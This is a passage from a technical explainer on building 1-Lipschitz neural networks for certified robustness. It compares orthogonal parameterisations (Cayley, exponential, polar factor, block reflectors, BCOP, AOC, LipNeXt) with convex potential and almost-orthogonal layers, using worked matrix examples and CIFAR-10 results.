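Orthogonal layers seem to make the certificate tighter without making the classifier harder to attack. On the same networks, under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, RKO classified 66.10% of test images correctly and Cayley 65.13%. RKO was thus slightly more robust to these attacks, but its certificates covered fewer images. The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy was 8.6 points for RKO and 6.0 for Cayley.

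The advantage of Cayley layers is clearer in a task that depends directly on the network's slope. Trockman and Kolter repeated an experiment by Li and colleagues that estimates the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images, where a higher estimate is better. Cayley layers reached 10.72, BCOP 10.08, RKO 9.18 and spectral normalisation 7.50, although the Cayley figure comes from a single trial at each of four learning rates.

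KWLarge is also shallow by modern standards, and Trockman and Kolter note that the benefit of preserving gradients may appear only in deeper networks. *LipNeXt* (2026) offers some indirect support for orthogonality, reporting that several newer 1-Lipschitz layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training even though they weren't designed to be. The choice among orthogonal constructions seems to matter less than network size. When Boissin and colleagues increased a BCOP-based network from 2.6 million to 41.3 million parameters, its certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 58.2% to 64.3%, a much larger gain than the 0.9 points that separated Cayley from BCOP on KWLarge.

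## What other ways are there to build orthogonal layers?

The Cayley transform is one of many ways to keep a layer orthogonal. Brau and colleagues group them by where the constraint acts. A penalty in the training loss can push the weights towards orthogonality. A parameterisation, such as the Cayley transform, computes orthogonal weights from unconstrained parameters. The optimiser can also step directly from one orthogonal matrix to the next. A penalty makes the weights only approximately orthogonal, so certified networks mostly use the other two approaches. For convolutions, each method gives up speed, exactness, or the ability to represent some orthogonal layers.

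### A penalty in the loss

Cisse and colleagues introduced the penalty approach in *Parseval Networks* (2017). For each weight matrix W, they add to the loss

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and β sets the strength. The orthonormal penalty in the GAN experiments had the same form. Their networks matched the best ordinary accuracy of the time and did notably better on adversarial examples.

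The weights don't settle at exact orthogonality, because the penalty is flat there. A singular value s contributes (β/2)(s² − 1)², whose slope is zero at s = 1, so any nonzero slope in the classification loss moves s away from 1 until the two slopes balance. If raising s lowers the classification loss at a rate of 0.4β, the balance is at s = 1.088, and ten layers with this norm have a Lipschitz bound of 2.3. Increasing β brings s closer to 1 but never exactly to it, so a certificate still requires measuring the norms after training.

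Brau and colleagues point out that the penalty is closely related to an exact method. If β and the learning rate are both ½, one step of gradient descent on the penalty alone is

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

This is the simplest form of the Björck–Bowie iteration, which Anil and colleagues used to orthogonalise fully connected layers. It changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2 and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. Starting from normalised M, it keeps the larger singular value at 1 and raises the smaller from 0.382 to 0.545, 0.737, 0.905, 0.987 and 0.9997 in five steps. Without normalisation, a singular value above √5 would grow without limit.

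Running more than a few of these steps after each update would make Parseval training too slow, so it stops before the iteration converges. If the network instead runs the iteration to convergence every time it computes its weights, the same formula becomes a parameterisation.

### Five maps applied to M

All parameterisations of square matrices give orthogonal weights, but they give different ones. The exponential starts from the same skew-symmetric matrix as the Cayley transform, A = M − Mᵀ, and computes

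exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

If A is skew-symmetric, the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), then A² = −I and the power series for exp(A) simplifies to cos(1)I + sin(1)A. This matrix has rows (0.540, 0.841) and (−0.841, 0.540), which is a rotation by one radian.

The polar factor of a matrix V, (VVᵀ)^(−1/2)V, keeps V's singular vectors and replaces every singular value with 1. It is the orthogonal matrix nearest to V, and the Björck–Bowie iteration converges to it. The polar factor of M has rows (0.894, 0.447) and (−0.447, 0.894), which is a much smaller rotation.

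Cholesky orthogonalisation writes MᵀM as LLᵀ, where L has zeros above the diagonal, and returns M(Lᵀ)⁻¹. In effect, it makes the columns orthonormal one at a time. For example, suppose M has columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first already has length 1, and subtracting the part of the second that lies along the first leaves (0, 1), so the result is the identity. The method needs no iteration, but Brau and colleagues list it only for fully connected layers.

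The block reflector I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ reverses every vector in the span of V's columns. The columns of M span the whole plane, so setting V = M gives −I.

| Map | Result for M | Distance from M |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley transform | Rotation by 90° anticlockwise | 2.65 |
| Exponential | Rotation by 57.3° clockwise | 1.08 |
| Polar factor | Rotation by 26.6° clockwise | 0.73 |
| Cholesky | Identity | 1.00 |
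| Block reflector | Half turn | 3.00 |

The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. This distance doesn't affect the certificate, since all five results have norm 1.

It matters which orthogonal matrices a map can reach. The determinant of exp(A) is e raised to the sum of A's diagonal entries. That sum is zero, so the determinant is always 1 and the exponential can't produce a reflection. It can produce the half turn that the Cayley transform misses, by multiplying A by π. The polar factor and the Cholesky map return any orthogonal matrix unchanged, so they reach all of them. But both fail on matrices without an inverse, and any continuous path from a rotation to a reflection must pass through such a matrix.

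### Skew orthogonal convolutions

Singla and Feizi extended the exponential to convolutions in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (SOC, 2021). Transposing a convolution means swapping its input and output channels and flipping the kernel in both directions. Subtracting the transposed kernel from a free kernel gives a skew-symmetric convolution A. The layer convolves the image with A repeatedly and adds the results with weights 1, 1, 1/2, 1/6 and so on. With a 3×3 kernel and five repetitions, each output pixel depends on an 11×11 window.

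We can only sum finitely many terms of the series, so the result is not exactly orthogonal. For M, the norm of the result is 1.118 if we stop after A², 0.972 after A³, 0.994 after A⁴ and 1.0009 after A⁵, so even the six-term version stretches some vectors slightly. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that noted this problem in SOC.

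With k terms, the error is at most ‖A‖ᵏ/k!, which is 1/720 for six terms and a norm of 1. Dividing the layer by 1.0014 would then make its certificate valid, apart from rounding. With a norm of 3, the bound for six terms is about 1, which is too large to be useful, so SOC rescales the kernel to keep A small. Xu, Li and Li (2022) object in *LOT* that this biases the layer towards the identity. In two dimensions, for instance, an A of norm at most 1 can't produce a rotation of more than 57.3 degrees.

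SOC handles zero padding unusually well because the matrix of the zero-padded convolution A is still skew-symmetric, so its full exponential is orthogonal without any wrapping at the borders. The rule that a zero-padded orthogonal convolution must have a 1×1 kernel doesn't apply here, because the finished layer's kernel changes near the border.

The main drawback of SOC is slow prediction, because the original layer repeats its convolutions for every image instead of storing one finished kernel. In the earlier test on 224×224 images, SOC took 8.55 times as long as ordinary convolutions to make a prediction, which was longer than Cayley layers took. Its training steps took 4.86 times as long as those of ordinary convolutions.

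### The polar factor at every frequency

Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT), by Xu and colleagues, computes the polar factor of a convolution. Like the Cayley layer, it works on the small matrix V at each frequency. It first pads the image with zeros to avoid mixing opposite edges, then takes the Fourier transform, multiplies by the polar factors, transforms back and crops the result. Cropping discards a little of the signal, so the whole layer is 1-Lipschitz but not exactly orthogonal.

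The difficult step is the inverse square root of VV*. Xu and colleagues compute it by Newton's iteration, which needs only multiplications. They start with Y = VV* and Z = I and repeat

Y ← ½Y(3I − ZY), Z ← ½(3I − ZY)Z,

where both updates use the old Y and Z. Z approaches (VV*)^(−1/2), provided that V is first scaled so that VV* is within distance 1 of the identity. The scaling has no effect on the final answer, because V and any positive multiple of V have the same polar factor. LOT therefore avoids the bias that Xu and colleagues criticise in SOC.

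In exact arithmetic, each round maps a singular value s of ZV to s(3 − s²)/2, as in the Björck–Bowie iteration. From the first round on, the singular values never exceed 1, so stopping early makes the layer shrink some directions but doesn't invalidate the certificate, unlike cutting off the exponential. However, convergence can be slow. A singular value of 0.001 grows by a factor of about 1.5 per round and reaches only 0.058 after ten rounds.

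Rounding error is the greater danger. Xu and colleagues sometimes saw the iteration become unstable in 32-bit arithmetic, so they compute the final weights once in 64-bit and store them. Lai and colleagues found that badly conditioned weights break orthogonality even in 64-bit. Starting from a common random initialisation instead of the identity was enough to make the layer non-orthogonal.

LOT can represent every orthogonal kernel of the chosen size, since the polar factor of an orthogonal kernel is the kernel itself. But Xu and colleagues found that its output responds very unevenly to changes in V. They start most layers at the identity and average each inner layer's output with its input, which makes training smoother but weakens the signal, as in other averaged residual blocks. Newton's iteration also makes training slow and uses a lot of memory. Once the weights are stored, a prediction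 needs only the two Fourier transforms and the multiplications, and Xu and colleagues report that evaluation took a third of the time their baselines took.

### Block reflectors

Lai and colleagues replace the iteration with the block reflector from the table and call the resulting layer BRO. Let V be a c × n matrix with n < c. The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects onto the span of V's columns, so I − 2P reverses n directions and leaves the other c − n unchanged. I − 2P is orthogonal because it is symmetric and its own inverse. BRO only needs to invert VᵀV, which is n × n, whereas a Cayley layer inverts a c × c matrix.

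The convolutional version of BRO pads the image with zeros and crops the result, as LOT does, but applies a reflector at each frequency in between. It needs no iteration or truncated series, so rounding is the only source of error before the crop. Lai and colleagues found that BRO takes much less time and memory to train than LOT, and it is also faster than SOC at inference.

A single layer, however, can represent only reflectors. If V is just the second column of M, (1, 1), the reflector has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0). It swaps the two channels and changes their signs, which neither the Cayley transform nor the exponential can do. But rotating the plane by 26.6 degrees, as M's polar factor does, takes two reflectors whose mirror lines are 13.3 degrees apart. Lai and colleagues likewise rely on depth to combine reflectors, and they found deep BRO networks competitive with LOT and SOC networks.

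V must not be square, because a square V always makes the layer −I, as the example with M showed. BRO is also limited by its use of the Fourier transform, which needs complex numbers. According to *LipNeXt*, mainstream software supports these only at a precision that takes as much memory and computation as 64-bit arithmetic, so BRO can't fully use hardware designed for low precision.

### Building the kernel from small shifts

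Layers that work frequency by frequency usually have kernels as large as the image. Li and colleagues designed block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP) to keep the kernel small. Its building block adds P times the channel vector at one pixel to (I − P) times the channel vector at the neighbouring pixel, where P is a symmetric projector (P = P² = Pᵀ). If P projects onto the first of two channels, the block leaves the first channel where it is and shifts the second by one pixel. Other projectors do the same along different axes in channel space. Because the block only moves parts of the signal, it preserves the signal's norm if the image wraps around at its edges.

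To make a k×k kernel, BCOP takes these steps:

1. Orthogonalise a free matrix to get H, which mixes the channels at each pixel.
2. Orthogonalise two more free matrices, each with half as many columns as rows, and multiply each by its own transpose. This gives two projectors, P and Q.
3. Extend the kernel by a vertical block made from P and a horizontal block made from Q. Each extension is a block convolution, which computes the single kernel that has the same effect as two convolutions in a row.
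4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k − 1 pairs of blocks are in place.

Building a 3×3 kernel takes two rounds. The construction does not depend on the image size, and the finished layer runs as an ordinary convolution. With zero padding, the layer is still 1-Lipschitz but loses a little of the signal at the border.

One of the two gaps in BCOP's coverage comes from the rank of a projector, the number of independent directions it keeps. Rank is a whole number and can't change gradually, so gradient descent can't change it. The set of orthogonal convolutions is split into separate pieces, and training stays in the piece where it starts. Li and colleagues proved that orthogonal one-dimensional convolutions with n channels and kernel length k form 2(k − 1)n + 2 pieces, or 258 for 64 channels and length 3. For 2×2 kernels on images, there are at least 2(n + 1)² pieces, or 8,450 for 64 channels.

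To solve this, they fix every rank at half the number of channels, doubling the channels where necessary. They proved that such a layer with 2n channels can reproduce any BCOP convolution with n channels, because the spare channels compensate for differences in rank. Doubling the channels quadruples the number of parameters.

There is no known way to close the other gap. Products of these blocks give every orthogonal convolution in one dimension, but Li and colleagues found an orthogonal convolution on images that BCOP can't represent. They left open whether a simple change to the construction would cover the missing convolutions.

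In *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework*, Su, Byeon and Huang (2021) build orthogonal convolutions from paraunitary filters, the signal-processing term for filters whose matrix preserves length at every frequency. An existing theorem factors every one-dimensional paraunitary filter into an orthogonal matrix and blocks like BCOP's. For images, the method applies one such filter along the rows and another along the columns. This covers all separable orthogonal convolutions (those that split into a horizontal and a vertical part), but not the others.

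Su and colleagues compute the orthogonal matrices with the matrix exponential, which covers only those with determinant 1, not all of them as they state. Their claim of completeness therefore needs that qualification even in one dimension. A more lasting contribution is their proof that modified versions of the same frequency condition hold for strided, dilated and grouped convolutions.

### Stride, groups and dilation

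Modern image networks depend on strided, grouped and dilated convolutions. A grouped convolution splits the channels into groups that don't mix, and a dilated one leaves gaps in its window to cover a wider area. Most orthogonal layers have no built-in stride and emulate it by rearranging pixels into channels, as Cayley layers do. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* introduces AOC, a method that supports all three directly.

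For stride s, AOC uses block convolution to merge a BCOP kernel of side k + 1 − s with an s×s RKO kernel, which gives a k×k kernel with stride s. The RKO kernel is exactly orthogonal at this stride because its windows don't overlap. For example, a 2×2 BCOP kernel followed by a 2×2 RKO kernel gives a 3×3 kernel with stride 2.

If the BCOP part adds channels and the RKO part then removes directions, their product may shrink vectors. For example, applying the column (1, 0) and then the row (0, 1) gives zero. With cᵢ input and cₒ output channels, AOC guarantees that the combined kernel is orthogonal by setting the number of channels between the two parts to the larger of cᵢ and cₒ/s² (rounded down).

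A grouped convolution is orthogonal exactly when the convolution in each group is. A dilated convolution applies the original kernel separately to interleaved grids of pixels, so it stays orthogonal if the wrapping at the border follows those grids. AOC also supports transposed convolutions, which enlarge an image and are common in image generators. For unstrided convolutions, AOC is no more expressive than BCOP, and it can't build groups of a single channel because BCOP needs at least two.

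Much of the gain over BCOP comes from the implementation. Block convolution is associative, so the program can merge pairs of small kernels in parallel instead of one after another. The time to build a kernel doesn't depend on image size or batch size, so its share of the total time falls as batches grow. In the test on 224×224 images, a training step took 1.75 times as long as with ordinary convolutions at a batch size of 128, and 1.13 times as long at 512. With BCOP's original code, a step at 512 took 2.03 times as long as with ordinary convolutions.

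### Letting the optimiser keep the weights orthogonal

Training with a parameterisation requires evaluating its map on every forward pass and differentiating through it on every backward pass. The alternative is to start with an orthogonal W and change the update rule so that W stays orthogonal.

An ordinary gradient step doesn't do this. Suppose W is the identity and the gradient of the loss happens to be M. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, and the directions that run along it at the identity are the skew-symmetric matrices. The optimiser therefore first removes the symmetric part of M, which leaves the matrix with rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). For a general W with gradient G, this tangent projection is

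g = G − W · ½(WᵀG + GᵀW).

A straight step along g still leaves the surface, just as a tangent leaves a circle. With a step size of 0.1, the new matrix has rows (1, −0.05) and (0.05, 1), and both its singular values are 1.00125. This error is small, but after 1,000 such steps the norm would be about 3.5.

A retraction turns the straight step into one that ends on the surface. One choice is W · exp(−αWᵀg), where α is the step size. In the example, this rotates the identity by 0.05 radians, or 2.9 degrees, and the result is exactly orthogonal. The Cayley transform and the polar factor can also serve as retractions. projUNN uses the polar factor, skips the tangent projection and saves time by approximating the gradient with a low-rank matrix. The optimiser applies the retraction only once per update, and the network contains only the finished weights.

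LipNeXt uses the matrix exponential, but it can usually cut the series short because updates in large networks are small, with learning rates around 0.001. It stops after the squared term if the update matrix has a Frobenius norm below 0.05, after the cubic term for norms up to 0.25, and after the fourth-power term for norms up to 1. It computes the full exponential only for norms above 1. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. SOC cuts off the same series, but it approximates the whole orthogonal matrix, while LipNeXt approximates only a small change to it.

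In the smallest range, one truncated update raises the norm by a factor of at most about 1 + 2 × 10⁻⁷. These errors build up over many updates, so LipNeXt replaces each matrix with its polar factor after every pass through the training data. This requires a full singular value decomposition, which would be too slow to run at every step.

LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, which regularly averages the current weights with earlier ones to steady training. Because the average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal, LipNeXt instead adds up the skew-symmetric updates since the last averaging and applies half the total to the earlier weights. On CIFAR-10, removing either the polar projection or Lookahead reduced certified robust accuracy by a little less than one percentage point.

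### Replacing convolutions with shifts

Brau and colleagues know of no retraction that works directly on a convolution kernel, so LipNeXt avoids trained kernels. The justification is a theorem that a convolution with a single channel, unit stride and wrapping borders preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign.

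The reason is easiest to see in one dimension. In an orthogonal convolution, the kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If the kernel has more than one non-zero entry, we can shift a copy until its first non-zero entry lines up with the last non-zero entry of the original. No other non-zero entries overlap, so the dot product is the product of these two numbers, which isn't zero. The kernel can therefore have only one non-zero entry. The same argument works in two dimensions if we line up opposite corners of the kernel.

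This argument assumes that the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide for a kernel of width k, so that the shifted copy doesn't wrap round and overlap the original again. LipNeXt's theorem omits that condition, and its published proof assumes without justification that all the non-zero entries are equal. On a row of four pixels, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) is a counterexample because it is perpendicular to all its shifted copies, and so preserves length without being a shift. The theorem also fails for the single-channel Cayley layer from the previous section, whose kernel covers the whole image. For 3×3 kernels on images at least five pixels wide, the theorem is true.

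Convolutions with several channels may still be useful despite the theorem, since BCOP builds many that are not plain shifts. LipNeXt recovers much of that variety by mixing channels before and after the shift. Its layer multiplies the channel vector at every pixel by a trained orthogonal matrix R, shifts some of the resulting channels by one pixel and multiplies by Rᵀ. BCOP's building block has the same form, but LipNeXt shifts in four directions at once and the optimiser trains R directly. A second orthogonal matrix follows, then an activation that takes the absolute value of a chosen share of the channels. When that share is one half, the activation is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation.

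Shifting one quarter of the channels worked best, giving 85.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.2% with no shifts and 79.0% when every channel was shifted. *LipNeXt* suggests that the unshifted channels preserve information about where things are in the image. The network also adds a trained number to each pixel position at the start of every block. With this addition, wrapping around at the borders gave better results than zero padding, which loses some of the signal.

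LipNeXt is fast for its size. On eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt model with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRO network with 86 million. The gap can't be attributed to the optimiser alone, because the architectures differ in many ways and LipNeXt also trains in 16-bit arithmetic.

### What a practitioner can use today

*Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source PyTorch library that collects many of these layers. For fully connected layers, it offers the Björck–Bowie iteration, the exponential, the Cayley transform, Cholesky orthogonalisation and a version of Gram–Schmidt. Switching between them takes one line of code. They all produce an ordinary matrix that the program can store after training, so the choice affects only training.

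For convolutions, AOC is the default and suits most image networks, especially those with large images or strides. Boissin and colleagues report that training with it takes at most 1.13 times as long as with ordinary convolutions at a batch size of 256. The earlier AOC paper reports 1.25 times at that batch size and 1.13 times only at 512, so the overhead depends on the software version and hardware.

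The library recommends its version of SOC for small kernels and for groups of a single channel, which AOC can't handle. This version computes the exponential once per update and stores the kernel, so the computation this takes no longer grows with the number of images. A tighter way of scaling the kernel also reduces the series from six steps to three or four. For applications that need only a 1-Lipschitz layer, the library includes faster methods that are not exactly orthogonal.

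Boissin and colleagues test each convolution by computing the singular values of its full matrix for small images, and use a faster method for larger ones. The error tolerance ranges from 0.0001 to 0.005, depending on the layer. Ten layers that each have an error of 0.005 could together have a Lipschitz bound of 1.05, so anyone who issues certificates should still calculate a proven bound for the finished network.

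The tests also showed that the original code for the Householder activation was missing a factor of 1/√2, which gave the activation a Lipschitz constant of √2 instead of 1. In a network with ten such activations, the true Lipschitz bound would be 32 times the assumed one, so the certified radii would be 32 times what the proof supports.

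## How can a residual layer be 1-Lipschitz without being orthogonal?

A residual layer x + f(x) can have Lipschitz constant 2 even if its inner branch f is 1-Lipschitz, as it does when f(x) = x. But when f(x) = −x, the sum is always zero, so it matters whether the branch pushes two inputs apart or pulls them together. Write Δ for the difference between two inputs and Φ for the difference between the branch's outputs. Then

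‖Δ + Φ‖² = ‖Δ‖² + 2Δ·Φ + ‖Φ‖²,

and the layer is 1-Lipschitz exactly when −2Δ·Φ ≥ ‖Φ‖² for every pair of inputs. The branch has to point against the difference strongly enough to make up for its own size. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, showed that a step down a convex function always does this, provided that the step is not too long. Their layer needs the norm of its weight matrix, but the matrix itself can be anything.

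### Residual networks as motion

If a network has many residual layers whose branches each make a small change, an input moves through it along a nearly smooth path. Each layer is one step of Euler's method, the simplest way to solve the differential equation dx/dt = F(x) numerically.

If two nearby points differ by Δ and move according to the same equation, their velocities differ by JΔ, where J is the Jacobian of F (the matrix of its partial derivatives). Half the squared distance between the points therefore changes at the rate ΔᵀJΔ. Any J is the sum of a symmetric matrix S and a skew-symmetric matrix A, and ΔᵀAΔ is always zero, as in the proof for the Cayley transform, so only S can change the distance. Meunier and colleagues prove that if the eigenvalues of S lie between μ and λ everywhere, then after time t the distance has been multiplied by a factor between e^(μt) and e^(λt). If λ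 is zero or negative, no two points move further apart.

To guarantee this, they choose

F(x) = −∇f(x) + Ax,

where f is convex and A is a fixed skew-symmetric matrix. The symmetric part of the Jacobian is then minus the matrix of second derivatives of f, which has no positive eigenvalues. On a line, the reason is easy to see. The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, so when two points move downhill, the right-hand one never moves rightwards faster than the left-hand one, and the gap cannot grow.

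### How long a step can be

Each residual layer takes a finite step, which can overshoot if it is too long. For f(x) = Lx²/2 on a line, the slope is Lx, so a gradient descent step of size h moves x to (1 − hL)x. A step of size h = 1/L sends every point to zero. A step of size h = 2/L sends x to −x, which preserves the distances between points, and any longer step increases them.

The limit of 2/L applies to every convex function that is L-smooth, which means that its gradient is L-Lipschitz. If G is the difference between the gradients at two points, such a function satisfies ‖G‖² ≤ L·(Δ·G). Therefore

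‖Δ − hG‖² = ‖Δ‖² − 2hΔ·G + h²‖G‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖² − h(2/L − h)‖G‖²,

which is at most ‖Δ‖² for any h between 0 and 2/L.

An implicit step, which uses the gradient at the end of the step instead of the start, has no such limit and is 1-Lipschitz for every convex f. But computing each layer's output then requires solving an optimisation problem. Meunier and colleagues tried this and found that training took far too long and the early results were not competitive.

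The skew-symmetric part needs different treatment. In continuous time it preserves every distance, but an Euler step doesn't, because ‖x + Ax‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖Ax‖². For A = M − Mᵀ, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the step lengthens every vector by a factor of 1.414. An implicit step shortens every vector by the same factor (Meunier and colleagues write that it lengthens them, which is a slip). Applying A to the midpoint of the step gives

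(I − A/2)⁻¹(I + A/2)x.

This is a Cayley transform, and in the example it rotates the plane by 53.1 degrees. Following the motion exactly for one unit of time rotates the plane by 57.3 degrees. The matrix for that rotation is exp(A), which SOC approximates. The Cayley and exponential layers are therefore two discretisations of the same motion.

### The convex potential layer

Since others had already studied the rotating part, Meunier and colleagues dropped it and built a layer from the descent alone. They needed a convex function with trainable weights and a known smoothness, and used

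f(x) = Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where φ is convex and the wᵢ are the rows of W. If σ is the derivative of φ, the gradient of f is Wᵀσ(Wx + b). For σ to be ReLU, φ(t) must be t²/2 for positive t and zero otherwise. If σ is 1-Lipschitz, f is ‖W‖²-smooth, because W and Wᵀ each contribute a factor of ‖W‖. The longest safe step gives the convex potential layer, or CPL:

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

The bound also follows directly from the layer's Jacobian,

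J = I − (2/‖W‖²) WᵀDW,

where D is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of σ, all between 0 and 1. For any vector v of length 1, vᵀWᵀDWv is at least 0 and at most ‖Wv‖², which is at most ‖W‖². The eigenvalues of WᵀDW therefore lie between 0 and ‖W‖², and those of J lie between −1 and 1. J is symmetric, so its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, and none exceeds 1. A map that stretches no short segment cannot stretch a long one, so the whole layer is 1-Lipschitz.

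With W = M and ReLU, the layer has up to four linear pieces, depending on which of its two units are active:

| Active units | Singular values of the layer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 and 1 |
| First only, with weights (1, 1) | 1 and 0.528 |
| Second only, with weights (0, 1) | 1 and 0.236 |
| Both | 1 and 0.708 |

If all units are active, the layer multiplies each right singular vector of W by 1 − 2s²/‖W‖², where s is the corresponding singular value. Vectors with small singular values therefore keep most of their length, whereas spectral normalisation shrinks them the most. A vector with s = 0 passes through unchanged, and one with s = ‖W‖ changes sign but keeps its length. Values in between shrink the vector, and s = ‖W‖/√2 reduces it to zero.

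Murari and colleagues analysed residual layers of the same form, with W already scaled to a norm of at most 1. One such layer can't rotate the plane by 90 degrees, because its Jacobian is always symmetric, but two in a row can.

MaxMin cannot replace ReLU inside the branch. The proof requires each unit's slope to be between 0 and 1, but MaxMin can swap units. With W = I, a swap turns the layer into x − 2·swap(x), which triples the vector (1, −1).

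### Estimating the norm

Because the layer uses ‖W‖², it is more sensitive than spectral normalisation to an underestimate of ‖W‖. One round of power iteration estimated the norm of M as 1.581, 2.3% below the true value. Dividing M by this estimate gives a layer of norm 1.023, but a CPL with the same estimate has norm 1.094. For small errors, the CPL's norm exceeds 1 by about four times as much as the spectrally normalised layer's.

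Meunier and colleagues estimate ‖W‖ with one round of power iteration per update in training and 100 rounds per layer before certification. They preferred power iteration to faster upper bounds because a loose bound makes the step too short and weakens the layer. A hundred rounds will usually be accurate enough, but they don't guarantee an upper bound on ‖W‖. Gram iteration could provide that bound with almost no loss, since any step shorter than 2/‖W‖² is also safe.

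### Results with convex potential layers

A CPL has as many outputs as inputs. To change the size of the signal, the networks add channels of zeros or drop some outputs, both of which are 1-Lipschitz operations. The smallest network, CPL-S, has 20 convolutional and 7 fully connected layers, and the largest, CPL-XL, has 120 convolutional and 15 fully connected. Meunier and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 with Cayley and SOC networks that they retrained, and with published figures for SOC+, which adds Householder activations and a loss term that encourages larger certificates. Certified robust accuracy is in per cent at each radius, and the time is for one pass through the training data.

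| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL-S | 75.6 | 62.3 | 46.9 | 32.2 | 22 |
| CPL-XL | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 | 163 |
| Cayley, triple width | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 | 31 |
| SOC, 20 layers | 78.0 | 62.7 | 46.0 | 30.3 | 52 |
| SOC+, 20 layers | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 | not given |

CPL-XL beats the Cayley and plain SOC networks at every radius, but it is much larger. In *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) list 236 million parameters for CPL-XL, 27 million for SOC and 21 million for Cayley. CPL-S is more interesting because it slightly outperforms the Cayley network in every column and takes less time to train. On CIFAR-100, CPL-XL was slightly behind SOC in both clean accuracy (47.8% against 48.3%) and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 (33.4% against 34.4%). The Cayley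 network's certified accuracy at that radius was 29.2%.

The layers also train reliably at great depth. Meunier and colleagues trained networks of up to 1,000 convolutional layers without batch normalisation, dropout or gradient clipping, although the deepest needed a few passes through the data before they began to learn. The Jacobian helps explain this, because no layer can amplify a gradient and an inactive unit subtracts nothing from it. With M and both units active, ten successive layers shrink the weaker direction to 3% of its length, compared with 0.007% for normalised M with rotations between the layers. However, the extra depth did not improve accuracy.

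Another experiment used a fixed step size, whatever the norm of W. With a step of 1, clean accuracy rose to 85.1%, and accuracy under an attack of radius 36/255 was 61.5%. The gain in clean accuracy suggests how much the Lipschitz constraint lowers it, but nobody can certify such a network without a bound on its Lipschitz constant.

### Rescaling a matrix column by column

A CPL still needs the spectral norm. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, found a rescaling that makes an ordinary linear layer 1-Lipschitz without any iteration or matrix inversion. For a free matrix P, let rᵢ be the sum of the absolute values in row i of PᵀP. The almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layer uses the matrix

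W = PD, where D is diagonal with entries rᵢ^(−1/2).

In other words, it divides column i of P by √rᵢ. For any vector w,

‖Pw‖² ≤ Σᵢⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ |wᵢ| |wⱼ| ≤ Σᵢ rᵢwᵢ²,

because 2|wᵢ||wⱼ| is at most wᵢ² + wⱼ². Setting w = Dv cancels each rᵢ and leaves ‖PDv‖² ≤ ‖v‖².

For M, the rows of MᵀM are (1, 1) and (1, 2), which sum to 2 and 3. Dividing the columns of M by √2 and √3 gives a matrix with rows (0.707, 0.577) and (0, 0.577), whose singular values are 1 and 0.408. The smaller value is only slightly better than the 0.382 from spectral normalisation.

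If the columns of P are perpendicular, PᵀP is diagonal and AOL just scales each column to length 1, so W is orthogonal. Otherwise, AOL may shrink the matrix more than necessary. For example, dividing the matrix with columns (1, 0), (0.5, 0.866) and (0.5, −0.866) by 1.225 would make it semi-orthogonal, but AOL divides it by 1.414, which leaves both singular values at 0.866. AOL can still produce a semi-orthogonal matrix when the columns aren't perpendicular, as when it turns the one-row matrix (1, 1) into (0.707, 0.707).

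AOL suits convolutions particularly well. It calculates one factor per input channel by convolving the kernel with itself, which takes the same time for any image size. It also works with zero padding. Folding the factors into the kernel avoids any extra time at prediction. For the 3×3 kernel with every entry equal to 1/3, where the flattened-kernel method failed, AOL gives the correct divisor of 3. For the two-channel convolution that acts as M at frequency zero, AOL gives the same factors as for M, so the singular values are 1 and 0.408 at every frequency.

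Prach and Lampert argue that training itself makes AOL layers nearly orthogonal, because AOL shrinks a matrix more when its columns overlap, which narrows the range of scores and raises the loss. In a trained 3×3 convolution, they found that most diagonal entries of JᵀJ were close to 1 and most others close to 0, though in another network a few pairs of columns were clearly not orthogonal. Their initialisation probably helped, since they set every layer that preserves the signal's size to the identity and gave the others orthogonal columns.

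Prach and Lampert's largest network reached 71.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified 64.0%, 56.4% and 49.0% at the three radii in the table above. At 108/255 it certified 16 points more than CPL-XL, but its clean accuracy was 7 points lower. Most of this difference comes from the loss function rather than the layers. They trained for a margin that would certify a radius of 1. When they reduced this target to a quarter, their smallest network had 77.4% clean accuracy and certified 63.0%, 47.6% and 33.0%, almost the same as the CPL networks.

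### One condition for several layers

Spectral normalisation, AOL and CPL look unrelated, but Araujo and colleagues derived all of them from one condition. They store each unit's weights in a column of W instead of a row, so W and Wᵀ trade places in the CPL formula. Let T be a diagonal matrix such that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues, which mathematicians write as

WᵀW ⪯ T.

Then both of these layers are 1-Lipschitz:

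- the linear layer WT^(−1/2)x + b, with any 1-Lipschitz activation after it
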